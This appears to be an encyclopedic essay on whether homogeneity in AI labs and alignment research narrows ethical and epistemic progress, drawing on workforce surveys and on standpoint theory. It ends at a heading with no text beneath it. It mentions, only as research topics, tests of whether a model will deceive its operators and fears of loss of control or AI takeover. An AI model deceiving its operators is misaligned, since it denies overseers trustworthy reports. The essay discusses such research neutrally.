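# Does a Lack of Diverse Perspectives in AI Labs and Alignment Research Narrow Ethical and Epistemic Progress?

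## Who works on AI and alignment, and what diversity can mean

The debate over diversity in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the people who build AI systems, study their risks and decide how those systems should behave. Most of these people are men, and many share similar schooling, professional networks and moral views. Critics argue that people this similar will make the same mistakes and fail to ask some moral questions. Others think only differences in worldview matter, or that the makeup of the field has little effect on its results.

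The question arises partly because so few organisations build notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 95 such models from 2025. Companies produced 91.6% of them, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42.

Developers also decide what their systems treat as right and wrong. A developer may write down how its model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution, and then train the model until its answers mostly fit the text. Its choices about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, or when it should contradict a user's religious belief, then apply to everyone who uses the product. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. Few people specialize in it. McAleese estimates in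 *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

A small group of similar people could go wrong through groupthink or correlated error. Groupthink is poor judgement that arises when a group's wish for agreement suppresses doubt and alternatives. Correlated error is the tendency of people with similar assumptions to be wrong in the same direction, which can happen even when they all speak their minds.

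### Kinds of diversity and kinds of progress

People who argue about diversity often mean different things by the word. Demographic diversity is variation within a group in gender, race, age, nationality and similar categories. Positionality is a person's place in social relations (class, work, country, exposure to harm, power) and how it affects what they notice and assume. Worldview diversity is variation in moral, political, religious and philosophical commitments. Cognitive diversity is variation in methods, training and ways of representing a problem.

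A team can have one of these kinds of diversity without the others. Suppose a company asks six people to draft rules for how a chatbot should talk about abortion. Three women and three men from six countries would be demographically diverse, but if all of them were secular liberals with doctorates in machine learning, they would differ very little in worldview or method. A team of six white American men that included a Baptist pastor, a Marxist economist and a libertarian engineer would have very little demographic diversity but a wide range of worldviews and methods. In both cases, we still wouldn't know whether anyone on the team had had an abortion or performed one, which is a matter of positionality.

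How closely the four correlate in real groups is an empirical question. It matters because most of the available figures describe demography, while many arguments that use them draw conclusions about worldview, and that inference needs its own evidence.

Epistemic progress means making fewer errors, gathering better evidence and considering a wider range of hypotheses, as when a lab learns that its test for deceptive answers fails in Hindi. Ethical progress means recognising moral claims that were ignored and finding better reasons for moral judgements, as when a lab begins to ask what it owes the people who label its training data. That example counts as progress only if the lab does owe them something. Ethical progress is therefore much harder to measure, because people who disagree about morality will also disagree about what counts as an improvement.

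### The safety and ethics communities

Two groups do much of the thinking about what could go wrong with AI. One is the AI safety community, made up of researchers and funders concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. A typical project might test whether a model will deceive its operators when doing so would help it reach a goal. Most alignment research is done within this community, and the large AI companies employ a good share of its members.

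Researchers in the AI ethics community mainly study the harms of deployed systems, such as discrimination, and who is accountable for them. They might examine whether a hiring tool marks down women's applications, or who is responsible when a false face recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest. Members of the two communities mostly write papers with others in their own community. Many people who build AI belong to neither, so figures for the AI workforce are a poor guide to alignment researchers, and vice versa.

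### The AI workforce

The broadest count covers what Stanford HAI calls AI authors and inventors, people whom the data company Zeki identified through visible output such as research papers, datasets and new models. The United States had 220,520 of them in 2025, of whom 27.65% were women. Among the 21 countries with figures, Saudi Arabia had the highest share of women (32.3%) and Japan the lowest (17.5%). The share of women has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010, while the field has grown enormously.

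That count has two weaknesses here. It leaves out China, which has the most AI publications of any country and produced 30 notable models in 2025, second only to the United States with 50. It is also very broad. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms, so a radiologist who publishes on tumour detection counts as much as an engineer who trains a frontier model.

Hiring data are the nearest thing to a measure of who now enters the core technical jobs at AI labs. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports figures from LinkedIn profiles. Women made up 26% of new US hires into AI roles in 2025, compared with half of new hires elsewhere. They made up 18% of hires with the title "member of technical staff", which is common in AI labs and often combines research with engineering. These figures cover one year's hires, not the whole staff, and many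 firms outside the few leading labs use the same title.

In the same data, annotators, who label examples and in some projects rate a model's answers, were split about evenly between men and women. Their median pay was $51,000, while the median listed pay for members of technical staff was $223,000. Annotators' judgements do go into the models, but they generally follow instructions that somebody else wrote. A headcount of everyone who works on a system would miss the difference in power between annotators and the people who instruct them.

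Women are even scarcer in senior positions. The trade publication CIO Dive, drawing on the same LinkedIn research, reports that women make up 20% of hires as head of AI and hold 13% of the most senior AI leadership posts at AI companies across 27 countries. Hinchliffe (2025), in *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women*, reported that more than two in five private AI companies in California had no women on their boards.

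In Europe, too, women hold a smaller share of the roles that engage more deeply with AI. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a brief from a European technology-policy think tank, sorted about 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide into three tiers by how deeply their work engages with AI. In the EU countries it sampled, women made up 36.7% of people in non-technical or adjacent roles, 24.9% of software and data professionals, and 20.9% of AI researchers and engineers. These figures are rough because the analysts inferred gender from first names and sorted the profiles with a language model that agreed with human labels on 80% of a test set of 100. Such errors could shift each share by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the tiers, particularly as the American hiring data show a similar pattern.

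According to a figure cited by Interface, 67% of top AI researchers at US institutions come from abroad. Interface's own data use the country of a person's university degree as a stand-in for origin. On that measure, Indian-trained people made up 19.0% of the US AI workforce in September 2025, up from 15.6% in April 2024, while the Chinese-trained share fell from 10.6% to 7.7%. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also used first degrees to trace the origins of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference.

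Evidence on where the leading labs' staff come from is thinner and more anecdotal. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers joining it. All were immigrants, seven of them from China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. These star recruits are not a representative sample of Meta's staff. Founders are easier to count, and IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of promising AI start-ups, or 60%, had at least one immigrant founder, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

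American AI is very mixed by country of origin, so saying that it lacks diversity, without specifying which kind, is at least partly wrong. It is less clear how much this mix affects the field's ideas, because the migrants have been narrowly selected by education. CIO Dive reports that 91% of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree, rising to above 95% in the best-paid positions. Among American authors and inventors in the Stanford data, 42% hold a doctorate and another 34% a master's degree. A graduate from Bengaluru and a graduate from Munich may differ in religion, politics and family history but still have learned the same methods from the same papers.

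### Alignment researchers

The most detailed picture of alignment researchers comes from a survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 researchers. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting a Google Form on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI where many alignment researchers publish and argue. It promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response.

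The questionnaire had three parts. Respondents first described themselves and their role in the field. They then completed standard psychological scales, including a test of five broad personality traits and an updated Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures the kinds of consideration a person treats as morally relevant. Finally, they rated statements about alignment on a five-point agreement scale, once giving their own view and once estimating the view of the community as a whole, so that the researchers could compare the two.

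Most of the respondents were under 30. Berg and colleagues report that the sample was 84% male but write elsewhere that men outnumber women "9 to 1". Both figures can be correct if about 9% of respondents were women and the remaining 7% gave another answer or none. If the other 16% were all women, the ratio would be closer to 5 to 1. Either way, alignment researchers in this sample were more heavily male than AI authors and inventors in any country that Stanford HAI covered.

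The survey also asked about politics and morals, which few surveys of AI researchers do. About 55% of respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, while four people, roughly 3%, called themselves conservative. On the moral questionnaire, the group scored low on traditionalism (respect for authority, loyalty and social stability) and high on compassion (fairness and care for the vulnerable). Scores on liberty (individual freedom and resistance to government control) roughly followed a bell curve.

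The group's worldviews vary. Close to half the sample did not identify as progressive, many wrote in their own political labels, and they differed on liberty about as much as any group would be expected to. But the sample includes few people who give moral weight to tradition and authority. Berg and colleagues did not find this surprising, since worry about rogue AI is a rather untraditional moral concern. They added that the near absence of conservatives could cause problems as safety researchers do more policy advocacy.

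The sample of about 125 people is a sizeable fraction of a field that then numbered between several hundred and a thousand. Respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research, METR and many smaller groups, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But they volunteered through a single website, LessWrong, which has a strong culture. An alignment engineer at Google who never reads LessWrong, or a Chinese researcher who works on the same problems in Mandarin, had little chance of taking part. The sample therefore probably exaggerates whatever traits set LessWrong readers apart, by an unknown amount.

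The survey is also more than two years old, and the field has grown a lot since. No repeat from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, but newer figures cover people trying to enter the field. MATS, a research fellowship that trains many newcomers to AI safety, published applicant counts by gender for four recent cohorts in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. Among those who completed the summer 2026 application and gave their gender, 918 were men, 430 were women and 25 were non-binary, so women made up 31%. Their share was 24% three cohorts earlier and has risen a little with each cohort.

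Selection did not undo much of this. In the summer 2026 cohort, 76 men, 30 women and one non-binary applicant met the programme mentors' bar. That is 8.3% of the men who applied and 7.0% of the women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Women made up 28% of the successful group, about the same as their share of American AI authors and inventors. This suggests that the newest entrants to AI safety are considerably less male than the people who answered the AE Studio survey in 2024. It does not establish that the field as a whole has changed, because applicants are not employees and most of the people who supervise research and choose its topics entered the field years ago.

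### Effective altruists

Much of the AI safety community has links to effective altruism, so the movement's surveys are a second, indirect source of evidence about who works in the field. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women, and 75% identified as white. The average age was 32. Politically, 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right.

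Respondents' education and diet show more clearly how distinctive the group is. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and nearly 30% one in the top 25. A quarter of respondents were vegan and another fifth vegetarian, rates far above those of the general population. Diet is a fair indicator of moral outlook here, since many effective altruists give up meat because they consider animal suffering a serious moral problem. The movement is arguably ahead of wider society on that question, which complicates any argument that a homogeneous group must be slow to recognise neglected moral claims.

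These figures describe effective altruists, most of whom do not work on alignment but give to charity, campaign for farmed animals, run organisations or study. The survey's organisers also caution that nobody knows the movement's true composition, and that less engaged members probably answer less often. Both surveys found hardly anyone on the right, but each is at most weak confirmation of the other. The two populations overlap and read the same forums, so whatever keeps conservatives out of one sample may keep them out of the other.

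### Politics inside the labs

Lab employees are a different group from LessWrong readers, and the public evidence about the employees' politics is mostly donation records. In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's staff and executives donated to the same side.

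The OpenAI case is evidence against the view that everyone in AI labs defers to the leadership. But donations are a weak measure of worldview. They cover only employees who made large donations, and they concern a single dispute, over regulation. People on opposite sides of that dispute might still hold similar views on religion, family or the moral standing of animals, including views that a Catholic bishop or a Kenyan farmer would contest.

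### Who speaks for AI in the news

People also influence AI through public debate, where journalists choose whom to quote. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, examined more than 78,000 US news articles about AI. Headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and journalists cited men as experts 4.3 times as often.

The two ratios probably have different causes. If women were cited in proportion to their share of American AI authors and inventors, men would appear as experts about 2.6 times as often as women. The actual ratio is well above that, but close to the ratio of about 4.6 to 1 among new members of technical staff. So the expert gap may partly reflect who holds the jobs that reporters regard as authoritative. The headline gap is far larger than the gap in any workforce figure, probably because headlines repeatedly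 name a few famous executives, nearly all of them men, and the count includes every mention.

The Shorenstein Center also surveyed more than 5,000 American adults. Both women and men tended to think that AI development represents men's needs and perspectives better than women's. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't establish whether AI systems actually serve men better, which could well vary by product.

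### Where the data run out

Gender is the only characteristic with figures for nearly every group, from applicants to executives. Even race is hard to measure at the companies that matter most. HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and other technology companies began publishing demographic reports on their workforces in 2014, after pressure from the civil rights activist Jesse Jackson. Google, Microsoft and Meta stopped in 2025, according to UnHerd (2025). The reports covered whole companies, so they would not have shown the makeup of the teams that train or align models, but they let outsiders follow a trend. In AI safety, MATS records the race of its applicants, but many of the groups are too small for firm comparisons, and one cohort has many missing answers.

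No good data exist on positionality. Counts of AI workers record degrees and job titles, which could be used to guess current income, but they don't show who grew up poor, who has depended on welfare, or who has been subject to an automated decision. Country of origin is no substitute, because a researcher from Lagos may come from a richer family than a colleague from Ohio.

Data on worldview come from the AE Studio survey for alignment, the EA Survey for a neighbouring movement, and donation records for some lab employees. There is little data on the religion and moral philosophy of the people who write the rules for widely used models, although these commitments are the most likely to shape those rules. Measures of cognitive diversity are even cruder. Statistics on degrees and specialisms show that computer vision and software engineering are common backgrounds, but two people with the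 same degree may approach a problem quite differently, and a physicist and an economist may use the same equation.

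## The view that social position shapes what researchers notice

One of the best-developed arguments for a more varied field concerns positionality, the kind of diversity on which AI has no good data. Its defenders think that a profession drawn from a few social positions has blind spots it cannot find by itself. In premises, the argument runs:

1. People's social position shapes what happens to them.
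2. What happens to people shapes which questions they think of asking and which assumptions seem natural to them.
3. A group rarely challenges an assumption that all its members share.
4. People exposed to a harm have more occasion to notice it than others do, and more reason to look into it.
5. So a field whose members come from a few social positions will overlook some errors and harms, even if those members are able and honest.

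Suppose a team builds a system that flags suspicious welfare claims, and it treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. Nobody on the team has ever lived on welfare. They check their code, test the model on fresh data and ask engineers at another company to review it. The model passes because the investigators who labelled the old cases also distrusted people who moved a lot, and the reviewers lead much the same lives as the team. Someone who had been evicted twice in a year might have spotted the mistake at once.

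More care would not have helped this team much. The philosopher Sandra Harding made this point about science in general in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). Peer review and replication can expose a bias that only some researchers have, because the others will get different results, but they are much worse at exposing one that the whole profession shares. Her remedy, which she called strong objectivity, is for researchers to examine their background assumptions as critically as their evidence, starting from the lives of people the profession has left out.

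The premises describe tendencies, since some people who have never been poor understand poverty well, and many poor people have never studied the rules that govern them. The conclusion also depends on how isolated the field is, because the team could have interviewed claimants or read a tenants' group's report. So the claim that a field can't find its blind spots "by itself" is most plausible for a field that consults nobody else.

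### Three claims in standpoint theory

Standpoint theory is the view that social position shapes knowledge, and that critical reflection from a disadvantaged position can reveal what others miss. Feminist scholars developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marx's idea that workers can understand exploitation that factory owners have reason to ignore. The theory contains three claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

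The most modest claim is that knowledge is situated. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, explains that people's position in a hierarchy of power, whether high or low, shapes and limits what they know, including know-how they can't easily put into words and the concepts they have for describing their own lives. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". Haraway argues that relativists perform the same trick, because anyone who declares all viewpoints equal also claims to stand outside them. Haraway wants researchers to be open about where they are looking from, so that others can hold them to account and combine several partial views.

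Another claim is that a standpoint has to be achieved. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued for this in a 1983 essay, reprinted as Hartsock (2020), *The Feminist Standpoint*. She held that women's lives differ structurally from men's because of the sexual division of labour, in which women both help provide for the household and do the work of mothering. A feminist standpoint can begin from that shared experience, but women still have to analyse it together, often through political organising, before they understand how this division of labour works and whom it benefits. Haraway agrees, writing that "identity, including self-identity, does not produce science".

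Wylie describes how women in archaeology's first cohorts that were more than 20% female raised neglected questions about gender and challenged sexist assumptions across most of the field. Yet nearly half the people at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Wylie concludes that social location can have some effect even on people who have not developed a standpoint, though she thinks these archaeologists' lack of contact with feminist work elsewhere limited what they did. Women already make up more than 20% of American AI authors and inventors, so a similar effect could be under way in AI. But a researcher's own experience of gender is obviously relevant to how men and women lived, which archaeologists study, in a way that it isn't to whether a training method scales.

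The boldest claim is that some disadvantaged positions give people an epistemic advantage, or a better chance of getting certain things right. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins drew on the experience of Black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They saw the household from inside without belonging to it, a position Collins called "outsider within". Wylie develops the idea through Blanche, the heroine of a detective novel by Barbara Neely, who cleans for a rich white family that is hiding a murder. The family talks in front of Blanche as if she weren't there, so she hears things their friends never would, and she checks what she hears with other domestic workers. She is practiced at reading her employers' characters quickly because her living depends on it, and she has no wish to believe they are good people.

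Wylie limits this claim to particular questions. Blanche understands this family and this crime better because she gathers more evidence and tests more explanations against it. On other questions, people in her position may be at a disadvantage, since oppression often denies them education and access to information. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border know in detail how managers squeeze more work out of them, but they may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Similarly, annotators who rate chatbot answers may know better than anyone at the lab where the rating instructions fail, but have no idea how the lab uses the ratings.

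These claims have different implications for an AI lab. If the only true claim is that knowledge is situated, the lab gains from almost any mixture of social positions. If standpoints take work to develop, recruits from unusual backgrounds will add little unless they have the time and freedom to compare experiences and criticise what they find. If particular positions give an advantage on particular questions, the lab should look for people with direct experience of the problem, such as welfare claimants for a welfare system, and a balanced staff might not include any.

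### Essentialism, and where the advantage comes from

Critics have long accused standpoint theory of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some fixed nature. A female hedge-fund manager and a female fruit picker may have little in common that bears on how an AI system should treat farm workers. Wylie replies that everyone in the debate now rejects both the idea that a category such as "women" has an essence and the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. She doubts that any standpoint theorist ever endorsed either. If essentialism appears anywhere, she says, it is in Hartsock's early use of psychoanalysis to explain how infants absorb gender roles. Harding criticised that approach in 1986, noting that the supposedly feminine outlook closely resembled one that other writers attributed to Africans of both sexes.

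The reply works, but once standpoint theorists give up essences, they have to find out case by case which social differences matter to which inquiry. Wylie accepts this and says that nobody can assume in advance that gender will be the important difference. Standpoint theory therefore gives a lab a reason to investigate whether hiring more women would improve its work on, say, deceptive models, but no basis for assuming that it would.

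The philosopher Lidal Dror raises a different objection in *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2023). Dror grants that oppressed people often know more about their oppression than others do, but denies that being oppressed gives them an advantage in principle. He argues that they learn from having certain experiences and a strong motive to understand them, and that a sufficiently motivated outsider could learn the same things by other means. For example, a social worker who has worked with hundreds of evicted families may understand eviction better than someone who was evicted once.

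Defenders can concede nearly all of Dror's objection for practical purposes. A lab chooses among the people who exist, and few well-paid engineers will spend years learning what a claimant already knows. The advantage might also arise just because a dominant group ignores what others report, as happens in some network simulations. But the objection does weaken the conclusion. If outsiders can acquire the knowledge, then a homogeneous field only tends to miss things it could have found with effort. The case for changing its membership, and much of the disagreement about hiring, then depends on whether researchers are likely to make that effort.

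### Abolition and the bias of the powerful

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has made a similar argument about ethical progress. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she describes right and wrong as a matter of principles that everyone could agree to live by. She argues that what people can accept is partly an empirical question, which philosophers can't answer alone because they are a tiny and unrepresentative group. People with power are in an even worse position, because they can impose rules without answering objections and so easily confuse what suits them with what is right.

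Anderson's main evidence is the abolition of slavery. She opens a lecture on the subject with John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about his work, and that he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

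Even sincere opponents of slavery reasoned badly about it. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated human rights, but proposed freeing slaves over several decades. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam summarises Anderson's explanation that Condorcet imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, whose brutality he knew about, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Condorcet applied the same principle to women, but Anderson notes that he wanted them to have equal rights at once.

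Anderson thinks argument alone rarely corrects this kind of bias, but that contention can. She uses "contention" for the ways people resist a rule imposed on them, including petitions, boycotts, escape and revolt. Contention forces the powerful to listen by making it hard for them to carry on as usual, and it gives them evidence. For example, American slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, but slaves kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. Anderson compares contention to placebos and blinding in drug trials because it doesn't guarantee a true conclusion but gives people more reason to trust the one they reach.

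British campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787. They published testimony, collected huge petitions and boycotted sugar, and Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807. In Anderson's account, as Tam reports it, black abolitionists also corrected their white allies. White campaigners tended to object to slavery's cruelty and offer slaves pity and protection, while black abolitionists demanded full legal and political rights.

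Tam objects that the British campaign doesn't fit the theory well. Most of the people who founded the societies, signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons, and the people enslaved in the colonies did not take part equally or directly. Tam also argues that many Britons already knew slavery was wrong but tolerated it because of shared expectations about Britain's commerce and standing. In Tam's view, the campaign succeeded by persuading them that the trade disgraced the nation. The research group Animal Charity Evaluators adds that historians generally agree the threat of slave revolts did little to bring about the 1807 ban, and that opponents of abolition invoked this threat far more often than supporters did. But enslaved people won their own freedom in Haiti, and a later uprising in Demerara, though it failed, eventually made British opinion more favourable to emancipation.

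The case for Anderson's view is stronger for the years after emancipation, when people had to decide what freedom would consist of. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In all three, freed people contested the terms on which they would work, and they won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for on moral grounds. White observers took freed people's refusal to work long hours as laziness. According to Tam, Anderson explains that the freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families, as people who valued independence might.

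This history suggests that a privileged group can sometimes recognise a wrong without much pressure from the people it harms, but is likely to misjudge what it owes them. The staff of an AI company might work out unaided that they owe something to the people who label disturbing content for them. They would be less reliable at judging whether they owed those workers higher pay, counselling or the right to refuse the work.

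Two difficulties remain. First, contention doesn't seem to be the only cure for moral bias. Animals, young children and future generations can't organise a boycott, yet laws on animal cruelty and child labour, and the many vegetarians among effective altruists, suggest that people can correct a bias against them. Second, social movements can be reactionary, as the University of Bath summary of Anderson's lecture points out. Under Anderson's theory of morality, widespread anger about a rule counts as evidence because it shows that many people don't accept the rule, but somebody still has to judge whether the alternative is better. Anderson proposes trying new arrangements and seeing whether everyone affected can live with them.

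Her argument also supports measures other than diverse hiring, such as unions and regulation. Contention works because the people complaining can disrupt business as usual. An employee from a poor neighbourhood may know what its residents would object to, but she depends on the company for her salary and perhaps her visa, so a union or a regulator might correct the company's moral bias more effectively than she could.

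### Social position and the making of AI

The best-known application of these ideas to the AI workforce is *Discriminating Systems* (2019), a report by Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They argue that discrimination in AI workplaces and discrimination by AI systems are parts of one problem. In their account, companies shut out or drive away women and people of colour, the remaining staff build products that work badly for those groups, and the products deepen the inequalities that kept them out. They argue that training more women in computer science isn't enough, because many would join workplaces that underpaid or harassed them. They also complain that programmes for "women in tech" tend to favour white women.

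The argument is weakest where it links who works at a company to bias in its products. Documenting a male workforce and a biased product does not show that one caused the other. A hiring tool that learns from a company's past decisions will learn their bias whoever trains it, and a diverse team under pressure to launch might release it anyway. Defenders can answer that staff choose the data, the tests and the launch criteria, and that somebody has to think of testing a system on dark-skinned women before anyone can find that it fails on them, as the Gender Shades audit did for face analysis. This mechanism is plausible, but how much difference it makes is an empirical question that *Discriminating Systems* does not settle.

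In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that much work on AI ethics inherits a Western rationalist ideal, in which a detached thinker finds universal principles and an engineer then applies them. She draws on African and feminist thought to propose a relational ethics, which holds that people are who they are through their relations with others, and that nobody can understand a harm apart from the relations that produce it. On this view, ethical work on an algorithm should begin with the people it affects most. Before improving a model that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for instance, researchers should ask why police arrest some groups more often and whether anyone should be making the prediction at all, questions that a technical definition of fairness would leave out.

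Relational ethics gives clearer guidance on where to begin an ethical inquiry than on how to settle it. People harmed by the same system disagree with each other, and some victims of crime in a heavily policed area may want more predictive policing. A company with hundreds of millions of users must also write general rules at some point. Birhane could reply that the rules will be better if the company hears these disagreements first, and that people should expect to revise them. But a lab would still have to decide whose view should prevail when the most affected people are divided, and her approach doesn't explain how.

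### Whose harm counts as catastrophe

Silva and Oduro (2026) apply the argument to the AI safety community in *Whose Safety?*. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued in 2003 that the modern West has mistaken one kind of human for humanity. Wynter calls this figure "Man" and describes him as rational, secular, prosperous and white. Colonisers defined Man against the Black and Indigenous peoples they treated as less than human. Wynter uses the term "overrepresentation" to mean that people take Man's well-being to be the well-being of the species.

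Silva and Oduro suspect that the same thing has happened to the word "safety". Researchers call it catastrophic when a model might help someone build a biological weapon, but when a model puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing, employment or the courts, they call it bias and leave it to the AI ethics community. Silva and Oduro see this division in the frameworks that commit AI companies to act if a model becomes too dangerous. Nearly all concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no trigger for racial harm. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. Silva and Oduro also counted research papers and found that safety papers hardly ever mention race.

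Safety researchers can answer that extinction would kill everyone, including every Black person. Silva and Oduro quote two versions of this argument. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humans are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said the prospect of AI replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". A person can hold this view without thinking that some people's lives are worth less than others'.

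In reply, Silva and Oduro maintain that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Slavery and colonial conquest were catastrophes for the peoples who suffered them, although humanity survived. These examples show that a definition of catastrophe based only on extinction would be too narrow, but not that extinction is a parochial worry of the rich. A better reply is that ranking a possible extinction above a harm already under way requires estimating how likely the extinction is and how much today's research could reduce that risk. If the people making those estimates have similar backgrounds and read the same forums, their errors may be correlated. This is a reason to consult more people, but the estimates could be too low as easily as too high, so we can't predict which way they would move.

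The companies' frameworks are also weaker evidence than they seem. A company may handle discrimination through its lawyers or a separate fairness team, so its absence from a framework on weapons and cyberattacks is little indication of how seriously the company takes it. NVIDIA's example does show that such a framework can also cover discrimination.

Standpoint theory has less to offer on extinction. People who have suffered from a biased welfare system can describe what it did to them, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Descendants of colonised peoples might think harder than most about being at the mercy of a more powerful actor with its own plans. That analogy may be useful, but it isn't the direct knowledge that Blanche had of her employers.

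### Whether ancestry discredits an idea

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres explain the safety community's priorities historically. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (which hopes to enhance human beings through technology), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to early twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the movements kept the eugenicists' idea of intelligence as a single quantity by which to rank people, and their hope of a perfected future. In their account, the result is a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost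 any mental task, which some people promise will bring utopia and others fear will bring apocalypse. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which they can test properly.

The usual objection is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher laid much of the foundation of modern statistics, and the fact that they were committed eugenicists doesn't make correlation invalid. Standpoint theory draws on Marx, and many governments that claimed descent from Marx killed enormous numbers of people, but that is no reason to reject Hartsock's account of housework. The TESCREAL bundle also groups together people who disagree profoundly, since some effective altruists campaign to stop the development of AGI while others work at companies that are trying to build it.

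Gebru and Torres's case is better understood as a guide to where hidden assumptions may lie. If researchers accept a concept mainly because their intellectual circle has always used it, and the circle first adopted it for bad reasons, they ought to check whether those reasons still shape how it is used. Some forecasts of superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale on which a machine could pass humans as humans passed chimpanzees, and the history is a good reason to re-examine that assumption. The history has little bearing on an experiment that tests whether a model lies to its operators, because the experiment requires no view about IQ. To discredit a piece of research by its ancestry, a critic has to find the inherited assumption in it and then show, mostly from present-day evidence, that the assumption is wrong.

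### Who reaches the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts that social position shapes knowledge. But in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and his later book *Elite Capture* (2022), he objects to the common habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the affected group when a subject such as racism comes up in a meeting. Schools, employers and immigration rules filter each group before any of its members reach a faculty meeting or a research lab, so those who get there are often its most advantaged. Táíwò calls the result elite capture, meaning that a group's better-off members take control of attention or resources meant for the whole group.

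AI labs are very selective, and most people in the field hold advanced degrees. A lab that asks its one Kenyan engineer what Kenyans need from a chatbot may be consulting someone who left a private school in Nairobi for Stanford and has never met an annotator. Her colleagues may feel that deferring to her has settled the matter. She also takes on the burden of speaking for some 50 million people, though she may know no more about them than a well-read foreigner does. Táíwò adds that people often learn little from suffering because it can leave them too hurt or exhausted.

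Standpoint theorists can agree with much of Táíwò's argument, since they also deny that identity automatically brings knowledge. Even a privileged Kenyan engineer may notice that a model handles Swahili badly, which is of some use to the lab. But the argument counts against using a lab's demographic figures to measure the perspectives it has access to, because the people with the most relevant experience of an AI system often have the least chance of working on one.

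Táíwò would rather build new institutions than arrange who speaks in existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents complained for months about foul tap water while officials insisted that it was safe. The residents knew from experience that something was wrong, but they needed tests to establish what it was. They found scientists willing to help, and the tests showed dangerous levels of lead. For the welfare system that mistakes evictions for fraud, the equivalent would be a claimants' group with its own statistician and access to the model.

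## The view that varied worldviews matter more than varied identities

Some critics trace a field's blind spots to the moral theory its members accept, the methods they learned and the books they all read, rather than to their social positions, as standpoint theorists do. On these critics' view, an AI lab could recruit from every race, class and country and still make correlated errors, because a graduate programme can teach people from anywhere to take the same things for granted. They therefore recommend worldview diversity, along with some cognitive diversity, and think demographic diversity helps only as far as it increases these.

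### Why opponents have to be real

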